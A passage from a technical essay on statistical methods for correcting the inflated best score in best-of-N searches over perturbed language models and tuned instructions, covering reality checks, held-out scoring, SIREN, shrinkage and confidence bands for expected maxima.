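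Tables can have more than two dimensions. For example, if several judges mark each answer, the judges form a third. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) handles any number of dimensions. In this example, its method would give each row, column and judge a random weight, and weight each cell by the product of its three weights. This method also tends to overestimate the variance a little.

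These results concern averages, but a best-of-N score is a maximum. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that row-and-column resampling works in large samples for averages and for other quantities that change smoothly with the data. A maximum over candidates is not smooth in this sense, because a small change in the marks can change which candidate ranks first. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2017) shows that even for averages, no method is uniformly reliable across all two-way tables, although an adaptive bootstrap works for any fixed table. Resampling candidates raises a further problem for a maximum, because it can only repeat candidates that the search has already found. Fresh batches avoid this problem, so the procedure above resamples prompts but not perturbations.

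### How high would the best score be by chance?

The prompt bootstrap can also test whether any candidate really beats the unperturbed model. White (2000) devised the method in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* for economists who try thousands of forecasting models on the same historical data.

1. Compute each candidate's gain, its measured score minus the unperturbed model's score on the same pool.
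2. Redraw the prompts, recompute all the gains, and subtract from each one the gain that the candidate had on the actual pool. This centres every candidate at zero, as if none were better than the unperturbed model.
3. Record the largest centred gain.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The average of the recorded values is the *chance baseline*, the best gain to expect from luck alone. The p-value is the share of redraws in which the largest centred gain is at least as large as the best gain actually observed.

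Centring removes the noise already in the pool scores, so the redraw's noise is no longer added to it. In the running example, the chance baseline is 3.24 × √5 = 7.2 points, exactly the gain that luck alone would produce among 1,000 equally good candidates.

White's example compares 3,654 models for forecasting the daily return of the S&P 500, each using three of 29 technical indicators, with a benchmark that forecasts the average past return. The best model has a p-value of 0.11 when tested as if it were the only one tried, and some readers would take that as weak evidence of skill. Accounting for the search over all 3,654 models raises the p-value to 0.37.

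In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) applied the check to rewritten instructions for the language model Gemma 3 12B. Most of the instructions came from automatic optimizers, and the rest were one-line edits of the original. The tasks were to detect toxic comments (CivilComments, in English, and a second set in six languages) and to detect contradictions between sentences (MultiNLI). The score was accuracy on the group of examples the model handled worst, with the two possible answers weighted equally. They used 4,000 bootstrap redraws and applied each one to every instruction.

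| Task | Instructions compared | Best gain | Chance baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 0.014 |
| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 instructions gained less than luck alone would give on average. On MultiNLI, the best gain was 2.7 times the chance baseline, which is good evidence that at least one instruction was a real improvement. The result for six languages is inconclusive.

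These baselines are high for test sets of roughly 2,900 to 5,000 examples because the score depends on one group at a time, and so on only a few hundred examples. The chance baselines for accuracy on the whole test set were about a third as large. On CivilComments, the best gain in whole-set accuracy was 0.7 points, below the chance baseline of 0.8, so the conclusion did not change.

The common redraw also adjusts for candidates that resemble one another. Twenty near-copies of one model have little more chance of a lucky high score than a single copy, and the bootstrap lowers the baseline accordingly. A formula based on κ_N assumes independent candidates and would set the baseline too high. But the baseline must come from the candidates under test. Marchenko and Somov found that the optimizers' instructions changed the model's answers about twice as often as the one-line edits did, so a threshold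 calibrated on the edits was too low. Similarly, a baseline measured on mild perturbations would be too low for stronger ones.

The p-value can be high even when the candidates differ in quality. Suppose that in the running example the unperturbed model is as good as the average candidate and has the same ranking noise. The best gain then has to exceed about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level, but it averages 9.7. Only about 28% of searches would reach significance, although the best candidate is actually 6.5 points better than the unperturbed model. As before, the main cause is chance error in the unperturbed model's score on the pool, which affects every gain. Measuring gains against the average candidate instead lowers the threshold to 8.7 points, and about 85% of searches reach it. However, that version tests whether candidates differ, not whether any of them improves on the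 unperturbed model.

Bad candidates can also weaken the test. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are gentle perturbations with a ranking noise of 1 point, and the rest are rough ones with a ranking noise of 3 points and true scores 20 points lower. The rough candidates have no chance of scoring best, but centring moves all candidates to zero, and the rough ones' noise then raises the chance baseline from about 3 points to about 9. A gentle candidate's real gain of 5 points would look like luck. Later versions of the test, which Marchenko and Somov cite, divide each gain by its own standard error, so the noisiest candidates no longer set the threshold.

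The check takes little memory to run during a search. White shows that, instead of storing the full table of marks, one can fix the redraws in advance and keep only the largest centred gain so far for each redraw. A new candidate's centred gain replaces the stored value if it is larger. A search over 5,000 perturbations with 4,000 redraws would need to keep only 4,000 running maxima, the best observed gain and the unperturbed model's marks.

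Subtracting the chance baseline from the best score would overcorrect for inflation, because the baseline assumes that no candidate is better than the unperturbed model, and real differences between candidates reduce the inflation. In the running example, the subtraction would leave 2.5 points of the winner's 9.7-point lead, although 4.3 points are real.

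## How can the inflation be removed?

Scoring the chosen candidate again on prompts not used to choose it removes the inflation on average. This takes extra labelled prompts, and the new score is noisy. Other methods make better use of the existing prompts or correct the score by calculation, but they need stronger assumptions or estimate a slightly different quantity.

### Scoring the winner on new prompts

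The chosen candidate's average score on held-out prompts is an unbiased estimate of its true score. The candidate was chosen before anyone saw these prompts, so it is no more likely to get lucky on them than any other model. On average, this estimate is lower than the best true score among the candidates, because the search may have passed over a better one.

This check needs little computation. The search in the running example requires 200,000 answers, but scoring the winner and the unperturbed model on 200 new prompts requires only 400. The precision of the check is limited by the number of prompts. If the two models differ in correctness on 20% of prompts, the measured gain has a standard error of 5.6 points on 64 prompts, 3.2 on 200 and 1.4 on 1,000. Reducing the standard error to 1 point requires about 2,000 prompts.

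Hu and Tang tested the check on the final instructions from 151 runs of their self-improvement loops with 16 selection items. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were typically off by 5.7 points, almost as much as the average true gain of 6.2 points. With 128 fresh items the error fell to 4.4 points, part of which was noise in the 300 items used to approximate the true gain.

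When labelled prompts are scarce, holding some out for checking leaves fewer for choosing among candidates. The table shows 400 prompts divided between these two uses in the running example, which has 1,000 candidates.

| Prompts for choosing | Prompts for checking | True lead of the chosen candidate | Standard error of its measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 5.1 | no check |
| 300 | 100 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
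| 200 | 200 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 300 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Held-out scores are also inflated if the held-out prompts influence the choice. Suppose a researcher runs five independent searches, checks each winner on the same 200 held-out prompts, and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. That score is about 2 points too high on average.

Hu and Tang saw the effect of reusing selection items when they tested a rule they call select-then-confirm. The rule chooses the best new instruction on one half of the items and adopts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. For single decisions on fresh sets of 16 items, this turned an average loss of 0.47 points per decision into a gain of 0.06. But in full runs, which used the same 16 items for all 20 rounds, the final instructions still scored 10 to 18 points higher on those items than on held-out ones. Their true gains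 were 1.6 points smaller than without the rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

Duplicate questions are another risk. Hu and Tang separated their sets by item number, then found that 12 questions in the TREC held-out set also appeared word for word in the remaining pool. Removing them changed the results very little, but searching for identical text is an easy precaution.

### Re-scoring a shortlist

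A researcher can improve the choice itself by re-scoring the top 20 candidates on new prompts and choosing again, rather than checking only the winner. In the running example, re-scoring 20 candidates on 200 new prompts adds 4,000 answers, or 2% of the number used in the search. Taking the candidate with the best average over both sets of prompts raises the chosen candidate's true lead from 4.3 points to about 5.0. Re-scoring all 1,000 candidates would raise it only to 5.1.

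However, the researcher has now used the new scores to pick the winner, so the winner's new score is inflated too. If the researcher picks the candidate with the highest score on the new prompts alone, that score averages 8.3 points above the mean, but the candidate's true lead is 4.9. The inflation is now 3.4 points, down from 5.4. An unbiased final figure requires a third set of prompts that the researcher didn't use for either choice.

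### Repeated splits

A single split wastes information because it uses each prompt only to choose a candidate or only to check one. Cross-validation divides the pool of prompts in several ways, each time choosing a candidate on one part and scoring it on the other, then averages the scores. The table already has the marks for all the answers, so this needs no new model runs.

The estimate is for a search with a smaller pool. In the running example, where the candidate chosen on all 200 prompts has a true lead of 4.3 points, the estimates average:

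| Prompts used to choose in each split | Prompts used to score | Average estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 180 | 1.8 |

Choosing on 180 prompts comes closest to the real search. Van Hasselt calls the usual arrangement, in which most of the data is used for choosing, low-bias cross-validation. He calls the reverse low-variance cross-validation because each choice is scored on more data. As with left-out scoring in the bootstrap, the average score measures the search procedure rather than the model it returned, and it is too high if the pool is easy.

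### SIREN: repeated splits with a confidence interval

Splits overlap, so their scores are not independent and their spread doesn't give a valid standard error. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), addresses this with the SIREN method. They designed it for tuned instructions and programs, but the calculation uses only a table of scores, so it could also be applied to perturbed weights.

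1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates. Score them on a separate pool of M prompts that the search never used.
2. Split this pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Turn each candidate's average s on the scoring half into a weight proportional to exp(s/t), where t is a constant called the temperature. The weights add up to 1.
4. Average the candidates' held-out scores using these weights.
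5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten random splits and average the results.

The smooth weights replace the usual rule of giving all the weight to the top-scoring candidate. Under that rule, a change in one prompt can change which candidate scores highest and make the estimate jump. Smooth weights keep the change in the estimate small, so calculus can be used to approximate each prompt's contribution to it. That contribution is the sum of the prompt's effect on the held-out scores and its effect on the weights.

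A *multiplier bootstrap* uses these contributions to compute the confidence interval. It subtracts their average from each one, multiplies each result by a separate standard normal draw, adds the products and divides by M. Repeating this 2,000 times gives the distribution of simulated errors that determines the interval. In one comparison, this method was 38 times faster than redrawing the prompts and repeating all the splits, and the intervals were almost equally wide.

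#### Simulations

Zhang and colleagues first tested SIREN on simulated candidates with known true scores. With 2 to 10 candidates and 100 to 2,000 prompts, its 95% intervals contained the target in 93.9% to 95.9% of trials. Using five splits instead of one made the intervals 22% narrower, and using ten narrowed them by only another 4%.

In a second simulation, intervals based on the top scorer contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time when two candidates were close in quality but not equal. The bootstrap missed the variation caused by the winner changing from split to split, so it understated the standard deviation by up to 15%. With smooth weights, the intervals contained their target between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

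The third simulation used 500 prompts to compare two systems, one with 3 candidates and one with 50, all equally good. The best measured score was 1.5 points too high for the smaller system and 4.0 points too high for the larger, so the larger system scored higher in 94% of trials. SIREN's estimates were within about 0.3 points of the true values, and its intervals for the two systems always overlapped.

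#### Results on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues then tuned instructions for eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They used two tuning methods with four budgets each, for a total of 176 combinations of model, subject, method and budget. Each shortlist had 6 or 10 candidates, and each evaluation pool had more than 1,000 questions. The table compares the best measured score and SIREN's estimate with a reference value, the average result of SIREN's weighting rule over 100,000 random splits.

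| Subject and tuning method | Best measured score minus reference | SIREN minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

Most of the gap in the middle column comes from a low reference rather than from inflation. The experiments used a temperature of 1 with scores expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, so candidates scoring 70% and 60% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. This makes the reference, a weighted average, close to a plain average of the shortlist. For one Qwen model with the smallest budget of random search, the best instruction scored 32.4% on mathematics, while the reference was 21.3%. Choosing the top scorer on one part of the pool and scoring it on the rest gave 32.3%, averaged over ten splits. The best instruction's score was therefore barely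 inflated, and nearly all of its 11-point lead over the reference was real.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two targets. When they compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the best measured score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Both methods correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. The inflation is small with ten candidates and a thousand prompts.

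SIREN therefore estimates the expected score of a candidate picked at random with the given weights, which doesn't exactly match any of the three quantities. If all the running example's candidates went into the shortlist, this target's true lead over the average candidate would be 0.04 points at a temperature of 1 and 0.4 points at a temperature of 0.1. A much lower temperature would bring the target closer to the chosen candidate's true score, but would also bring back the instability that the smooth weights avoid.

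The guarantee also holds only for the given shortlist. A new batch of perturbations would produce a different shortlist, and the interval does not account for this perturbation randomness. The proof assumes that the number of candidates stays fixed while the number of prompts grows. This assumption fits 10 candidates on 1,000 prompts much better than 1,000 candidates on 200 prompts.

### Shrinking the winner's lead

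If someone knows how much of the spread in measured scores is real, they can correct the winner's score without any new prompts. The correction multiplies the winner's lead over the average candidate by the reliability:

estimated true score = average score + τ² / (τ² + ω²) × (best score − average score)

In the running example, the reliability is 4/9, so the chosen candidate's lead of 9.7 points becomes an estimated true lead of 4.3. Both τ and ω come from the table of marks the search has already produced. With 1,000 candidates, the margin of error on τ² given earlier shifts the corrected lead by only about 0.2 points. A single winner's true lead still varies around the corrected value with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

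Shrinkage corrects for ranking noise but not for error that all candidates share. If the pool is 2.6 points easier than average, the average candidate scores 62.6% and the winner about 72.3%. Shrinkage lowers the winner's score to 66.9%, but its true score averages 64.3%. The winner's corrected lead over the average candidate, 4.3 points, is still right, so it is safer to report the lead than the score.

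The correction can also fail when the true scores are not normally distributed. In the earlier example with 950 similar candidates and 50 damaged ones, the winner leads the overall average by 8.3 points. The overall reliability of 0.44 reduces this to 3.7 points, more than twice the true lead of 1.7. Setting the damaged group aside fixes the problem:

- The average of the other 950 candidates is 0.4 points above the overall average, so the winner leads them by 7.9.
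- Their reliability is 1/6, which reduces 7.9 to 1.3.
- Adding back the 0.4 gives the correct 1.7.

This works if the damaged candidates form a clearly separate group. Cutting off the lower part of a continuous distribution would distort the estimated spread of the rest.

#### How well shrinkage worked in tests

Hu and Tang estimated the reliability from the scores a loop had already recorded and used it to shrink the measured lead of each round's best instruction over the others. With 16 items, the average corrected lead was within 0.6 points of the average lead on held-out items, while the uncorrected lead was 5.0 points off. Reliability estimates from a single run were imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. A loop produces only four candidates per round, so a search over 1,000 perturbations should estimate reliability much more precisely.

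The correction worked less well for the total gain over a whole run. The table gives the average error in points, then the typical size of a single error (the root-mean-square error).

| Estimate of a run's total gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection items | +10.8, 15.5 | +6.1, 9.0 | +1.8, 4.7 |
| Shrunk score | +0.7, 10.7 | −0.7, 7.6 | −1.4, 5.3 |
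| Score on 64 fresh items | 0.0, 5.7 | −0.1, 6.3 | 0.0, 6.7 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average error with 16 items, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Under the loop's usual rule of adopting any measured improvement, the average error in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage corrected too much on TREC, where the first changes were large real gains, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. On those two datasets, repeated selection on the same items had built up an error shared by all the candidates' scores, which comparing candidates can't reveal. A single best-of-N search doesn't accumulate error this way.

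With 256 selection items, the uncorrected score was more accurate than either alternative because its bias, 1.8 points, was smaller than the noise added by using 64 fresh items. An unbiased check can therefore be less accurate than a biased score, especially if it uses far fewer prompts than the search did.

### Choosing by corrected scores

If ω and τ are the same for every candidate, shrinkage lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't select a better model.

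Shrinking the scores can change the ranking when some are noisier than others. In the earlier example with 500 gentle and 500 rough perturbations, the search almost always picked a rough one, although the gentle ones were truly 2 points better. Shrinking each candidate's score towards the average for candidates with the same noise scale would correct this. Candidates of the same kind don't truly differ in this example, so every gentle one would get an estimate of 60% and every rough one 58%.

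A correction can also change the ranking if it uses the scores of similar candidates. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model in which nearby points are likely to have similar values. Its estimate for a candidate, called the *posterior mean*, combines the candidate's own score with those of its neighbours. The correction therefore lowers a high score a lot when the neighbouring scores are mediocre, but less when they are also high.

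Cendra and colleagues could use this method because their candidates have neighbours. They built every perturbation from the same 64 random directions, so candidates with similar coefficients have similar weights. On GSM8K, they chose candidates by posterior mean and used a search rule that allows for noisy scores. The worst of nine runs then reached 71%, and the best run was no worse than before. They changed the choice rule and the search rule at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the choice rule contributed.

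RandOpt would benefit less because its candidates have no close neighbours. Two independent random perturbations of a billion weights are almost exactly at right angles, so all candidates at a given noise scale are about equally far apart. A Gaussian process based on these distances would do little more than shrink each score towards the average for its noise scale.

Cendra and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, using 1,000 selection prompts instead of 200. The worst run rose from about 68.2% to 70.6% and the best from 71.0% to 73.5%. This is a real improvement in the chosen models, but it requires five times as many answers. In the running example, the same change with 200 candidates would add 1.3 points to the chosen candidate's true lead and cut the inflation from 4.6 points to 1.2.

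### Why the best true score is harder to estimate

Fresh prompts give an unbiased estimate of the chosen candidate's true score, but van Hasselt explains that in general no unbiased estimator exists for the best true score among the N candidates. Blumenthal and Cohen proved this in 1968 for two normal distributions, and Dhariyal, Sharma and Krishnamoorthy extended the proof in 1985 to any number of options and more kinds of distribution.

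The case of two candidates shows why. Let d be the difference between their true scores. The higher score is their average plus |d|/2, and |d| has a sharp corner at d = 0, where the better candidate changes. With normally distributed noise, the average result of any estimator changes smoothly with d, because a tiny change in the true scores only slightly changes the probability of each possible set of measurements. A smooth curve can't fully match one with a corner, so any estimator must be biased for some values of d.

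The common estimators of the best candidate's true score err in known directions. The best measured score is too high on average, and the held-out score of the chosen candidate is too low on average because the search sometimes picks the wrong one. In the running example, they give leads of 9.7 and 4.3 points, while the best true lead is 6.5. Their midpoint, 7.0, is fairly close, but van Hasselt warns against averaging the two. If all the candidates were equally good, the estimates would be 7.2 and 0, and their midpoint of 3.6 would be far from the true value of 0.

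Neither estimator is always more accurate. Van Hasselt simulated advertisements with true click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%, dividing 300,000 visitors among them. The highest observed rate was the most accurate estimate of the best true rate with 30 advertisements, but the least accurate with 3,000. In another simulation, which compared curves fitted to noisy data, cross-validation had ten times as much bias as taking the best result.

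One way around the problem is to model the whole population of candidates. If true scores are normal with standard deviation τ, the best of N is on average κ_N τ above the mean, or 6.5 points in the running example. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns estimators that are unbiased for every possible set of true scores, whereas the population formula only has to be right on average over sets drawn from the assumed distribution. However, the formula depends on the assumed shape of the upper tail. In the earlier example with ten excellent candidates among 1,000, τ is also about 2 points, but the best candidate is almost 20 points above the mean.

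Assuming a distribution without checking it against the data can leave most of the bias in place. In van Hasselt's example, two options each succeed half the time, and each option is tried twice. The higher observed success rate averages 0.69. A Bayesian calculation that treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average of 0.66, still far above the true value of 0.5. This assumption implies that the better of two options succeeds two thirds of the time on average, and the implied figure rises with more options. Estimating τ from the scores avoids this mistake.

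### Dividing answers between candidates and prompts

A researcher can also prevent much of the inflation when planning the search. The table shows four ways to allocate 200,000 answers. The first three result columns are for the running example's true spread of 2 points, and the last two give the chosen candidate's true lead for a smaller or larger spread.

| N | n | Best measured score | True lead of the chosen candidate | Inflation | True lead if τ = 1 | True lead if τ = 4 |
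|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 400 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 11.3 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.9 |

With τ = 2, testing 200 candidates on 1,000 prompts gives the best model of the four, and its measured score is much closer to its true score. The last three rows differ little, so the split matters little as long as the pool is not too small. Anyone comparing these searches by their best measured scores would choose the first row, which gives the worst model.

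The best split between candidates and prompts depends on how much the candidates truly differ (τ). If they differ little, finding the better ones takes many prompts, and extra candidates raise the best score mostly by luck. If they differ a lot, 200 prompts are enough to recognise a good one, so it is worth trying more candidates. A pilot search can estimate τ before most of the budget is used.

Giving every candidate the same number of prompts is wasteful, since most can be ruled out early. Suppose the researcher tests all 1,000 candidates on 100 prompts, then tests the best 100 on another 1,000 prompts, and picks the one with the highest average over all 1,100. This also takes 200,000 answers, but in the running example it raises the chosen candidate's true lead to about 5.7 points, from 4.9 for the best single-stage search in the table. Hu and Tang note that some tools for optimizing instructions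 already focus their scoring on promising candidates in a similar way. The winner's score on the second set of prompts is still about 1.2 points too high, so the final figure must still come from fresh prompts.

This is practical only if there are enough labelled prompts. The two-stage search needs 2,100, including a separate 1,000 for the final check. GSM8K is large enough, with 8,792 problems, but a benchmark the size of MATH-500 would be too small even for the second stage alone.

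## How precisely can the best of N be estimated, and how should it be reported?

Suppose a researcher has scored M perturbations on one prompt pool and wants to estimate the average best score among N perturbations, where N is at most M. (Earlier formulas used M for a measured score, which is now y.) Scoring 1,000 perturbations once gives an unbiased estimate for N = 1,000 but no useful upper limit, because half of all such searches end with a best score below the median best of 1,000. A 95% upper limit that assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution requires at least 4.3 times as many perturbations as the N of interest.

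Much of the theory comes from hyperparameter search, where researchers try random training settings, such as learning rates, and keep the best result. Like RandOpt, this takes the best of many independent draws. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared two text classifiers, trying 50 random settings for each. The simpler one had the higher expected best score with fewer than ten tries, but the neural network overtook it with more. A claim that one kind of perturbation beats another therefore needs to include the N at which it holds.

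### The distribution of the best score

Let F(y) be the probability that one random perturbation scores at most y on the pool. The best of N scores at most y only if all N do. Because the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(best of N ≤ y) = F(y)^N

In the running example, 1% of perturbations score above 67%, so F(67%) is 0.99. The best of 100 is at or below 67% with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. For the best of 1,000, the probability is 0.004%.

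F is unknown, but the M observed scores approximate it. We sort them from lowest to highest and estimate the expected best of N as a weighted average, where each score's weight is its chance of being the largest in a random draw of N from the M. There are two ways to make that draw.

- With replacement, the same score can come up more than once. The j-th lowest score is the largest with probability (j/M)^N − ((j−1)/M)^N. Dodge and colleagues proposed this estimator.
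- Without replacement, all N scores come from different perturbations. The j-th lowest is the largest if the other N − 1 come from the j − 1 scores below it, which has probability C(j−1, N−1) / C(M, N). This version comes from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*.

The table applies both to five invented scores, with N = 3.

| Measured score | Weight with replacement | Weight without replacement |
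|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 60% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 61% | 15.2% | 10% |
| 63% | 29.6% | 30% |
| 68% | 48.8% | 60% |
| **Estimated best of three** | **64.9%** | **65.8%** |

The estimate with replacement is lower because a draw may contain the same perturbation more than once, which leaves fewer different scores to choose from. With N = 5, the estimates are 66.2% with replacement and 68% without. Without replacement, only one draw is possible, so the estimate is the highest score observed.

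Neither estimator needs simulation. The version without replacement also improves on splitting 5,000 perturbations into five batches and averaging the best score from each, because it averages over every possible set of 1,000 and so doesn't depend on how the perturbations are batched.

### Bias against variance

Any N different perturbations from the M are a valid random search of size N, so drawing without replacement gives an unbiased estimate. Tang and colleagues prove that drawing with replacement never gives a higher estimate, and that its estimate is too low on average for any N above 1 unless all the scores are equal. They also show that this bias can reverse a comparison. In simulations based on real results from two document classifiers, with 25 scores for each, the wrong classifier had the higher average estimate for 20 to 25 tries.

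Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that an estimator's accuracy depends on its variance as well as its bias. They simulated 10,000 samples of 30 scores each from a nearly normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 7 points. Drawing without replacement had the highest variance, and drawing with replacement had the lowest mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. A third estimator, which counts each possible collection of scores once regardless of order, had the lowest variance but the largest bias. It gives 64.4% in the example above.

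They then took 100 real training runs of each of two classifiers, repeatedly drew 15 to 30 runs of each, and checked which classifier had the higher estimated best score. The unbiased estimator was wrong most often, so they recommend drawing with replacement.

That comparison set N equal to M, which is the hardest case for the unbiased estimator because its value then depends on a single score. With all 100 runs, the three estimators gave very similar curves. The choice of estimator also matters little in the running example. Drawing with replacement underestimates by about 0.4 points on average when M = N = 1,000, and by about 0.1 points when M = 5,000. The unbiased estimator is better for averaging over many searches, since averaging reduces variance but not bias.

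### Choosing on one score and reporting another

Both estimators describe the best *measured* score, so their results include the inflation. In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) avoid this by ranking the trained models by one score and applying the weights to each model's second score.

Suppose the five candidates in the table, from lowest to highest measured score, score 59%, 62%, 60%, 61% and 63% on held-out prompts. The weights without replacement give

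0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 61 + 0.6 × 63 = 62.1%

as the expected held-out score of a candidate chosen as the best of three. The weights with replacement, which Bajgar and colleagues use, give 61.9%. Both are 3 to 4 points below the corresponding estimates of the best measured score.

If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, the same quantity has a simple formula:

average held-out score + ρ × (standard deviation of held-out scores) × κ_N

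Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores across candidates. In the running example, scores on two pools of 200 prompts would have a correlation of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 3 points each. The formula gives 0.44 × 3 × 3.24 = 4.3 points, which is the true lead of the chosen candidate.

The correlation between validation and test scores therefore determines how much a search can raise the expected test score. Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times, changing only the random seed. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.18, so picking the best of five runs would raise the expected test score by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. When they also varied the reading model's hyperparameters, the correlation rose to 0.83. The expected test accuracy of the chosen model was then 61.3% with one run, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with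 20.

Scoring every candidate on a second, equally large set of prompts doubles the compute a search needs. Running several batches and scoring only each batch's winner on held-out prompts takes less compute.

### Why redrawing the perturbations fails

The prompt bootstrap redraws prompts. A researcher might be inclined to measure perturbation randomness the same way, by redrawing M perturbations from the M already scored, recording the best score, repeating this thousands of times, and reporting the range of the middle 95% of those best scores.

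This fails because no redraw can contain a score above the observed best. A single draw misses the best perturbation with probability 1 − 1/M, so a full redraw includes it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/M)^M

which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as M grows. In another 23% of redraws, the best score is the second-highest observed. The redraws therefore pile up on a few values instead of spreading out as the results of new searches would, and collecting more perturbations doesn't help.

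In the running example, with M = N = 1,000, the upper end of the interval is the observed best score. In about 55% of searches, that score falls below the expected best, so the interval excludes it. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval (the share of intervals that contain the true value) is therefore at most about 45%.

Redrawing prompts avoids this problem because a new set of prompts changes every candidate's average, so the best score in a redraw can exceed the observed one.

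Tang and colleagues tested the method by simulating searches with 50 scores each, using distributions fitted to real results, and building bootstrap intervals for the expected best of N. Coverage fell from the intended 95% to about 70% by N = 20, even though M was two and a half times N. Bajgar and colleagues faced the same limitation when studying how much the best result varies, so they added small random amounts to the redrawn scores to let them take new values.

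### Drawing fewer perturbations

One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer than M scores each time. A small redraw usually misses the observed best, so its maximum varies more like the maximum of a new sample. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet reviewed the theory in 1997. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), Swanepoel showed in 1986 that, under certain conditions, the method correctly estimates the distribution of a maximum.

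Results from small redraws apply to small searches, so they must be rescaled for a search of size M. Dalitz and Lögler (2024) explain in *moonboot* that this rescaling requires knowing how fast the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. They tested the method on the maximum of a uniform distribution, where the error shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Estimating this rate from the data was unreliable. With 100 observations, the estimated exponent ranged from 0.68 to 1.11 depending on the settings, while the true value was 1.

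The size of the redraws matters too. Dalitz and Lögler compared three rules for choosing it from the data. Coverage approached 95% in large samples under two of the rules but stayed too low under the third, which always set the size to a fixed share of the sample. They recommend the rule from Bickel and Sakov's *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap* (2008).

A uniform distribution has a sharp upper cutoff, which the sample maximum quickly approaches as M grows. Normally distributed scores have no cutoff, so the best score keeps rising slowly with M and the 1/M rate doesn't apply. Success with uniform data is therefore weak evidence of success with perturbed models.

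Rescaling is unnecessary when N is much smaller than M. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) builds a library of results many times larger than the search it simulates, then repeatedly draws a search's worth of results from the library and keeps the best of each draw. With 5,000 perturbations and N = 1,000, a draw would include the library's best result only 18% of the time. The spread of the best results across draws then shows roughly how much single searches differ, but it doesn't measure how far the library may be from the true distribution.

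### Confidence bands for the best of N

A safer approach is to put limits on F first and then convert them into limits on the best score. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) does this in three steps.

1. **Bound the score distribution.** If scores are continuous, F at the i-th lowest of M scores behaves like the i-th lowest of M uniform draws between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F. This gives a known distribution, Beta(i, M + 1 − i), and hence an interval for F at each observed score. Lourie and colleagues use simulation to widen these intervals until all of them hold at once with 95% probability. Since F never decreases, the intervals also limit it between the observed scores.
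2. **Raise the bounds to the power N.** If F(y) lies between two limits, F(y)^N lies between their N-th powers.
3. **Read off the median.** The median best of N is the score at which F(y)^N reaches one half. The upper limit on F gives the lower limit on this score, and the lower limit on F gives its upper limit.

The result is a band around the whole curve of median best scores against N. The method assumes independent draws, so it suits RandOpt but not Bayesian optimization.

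In the running example, the median best of 1,000 is 9.6 points above the average candidate, almost the same as the mean of 9.7, but it is much easier to bound. With 5,000 scores, a 95% lower limit on F allows up to a 45% chance that the best of 1,000 beats every observed score. We can't tell from the data by how much, so bounding the mean from above requires assuming a perfect score in all those cases, which gives about 84%. The median doesn't depend on how high those scores are, because their chance is below 50%, so its upper limit is the highest observed score, typically about 71%.

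#### Coverage tests

Lourie and colleagues tested the bands on realistic distributions with known medians. They trained two language models, DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, with 1,024 random settings each, fitted smooth distributions to the accuracies, and simulated 1,024 searches of 48 draws each from these distributions. At every confidence level, the bands contained the entire true curve as often as they should.

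They also repeated the bootstrap test with 50 draws, using both estimators of the expected best. Coverage was near 95% for small N but dropped sharply as N grew. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the bootstrap failed at the easier one, which required covering only one point of the curve at a time.

#### Tied scores

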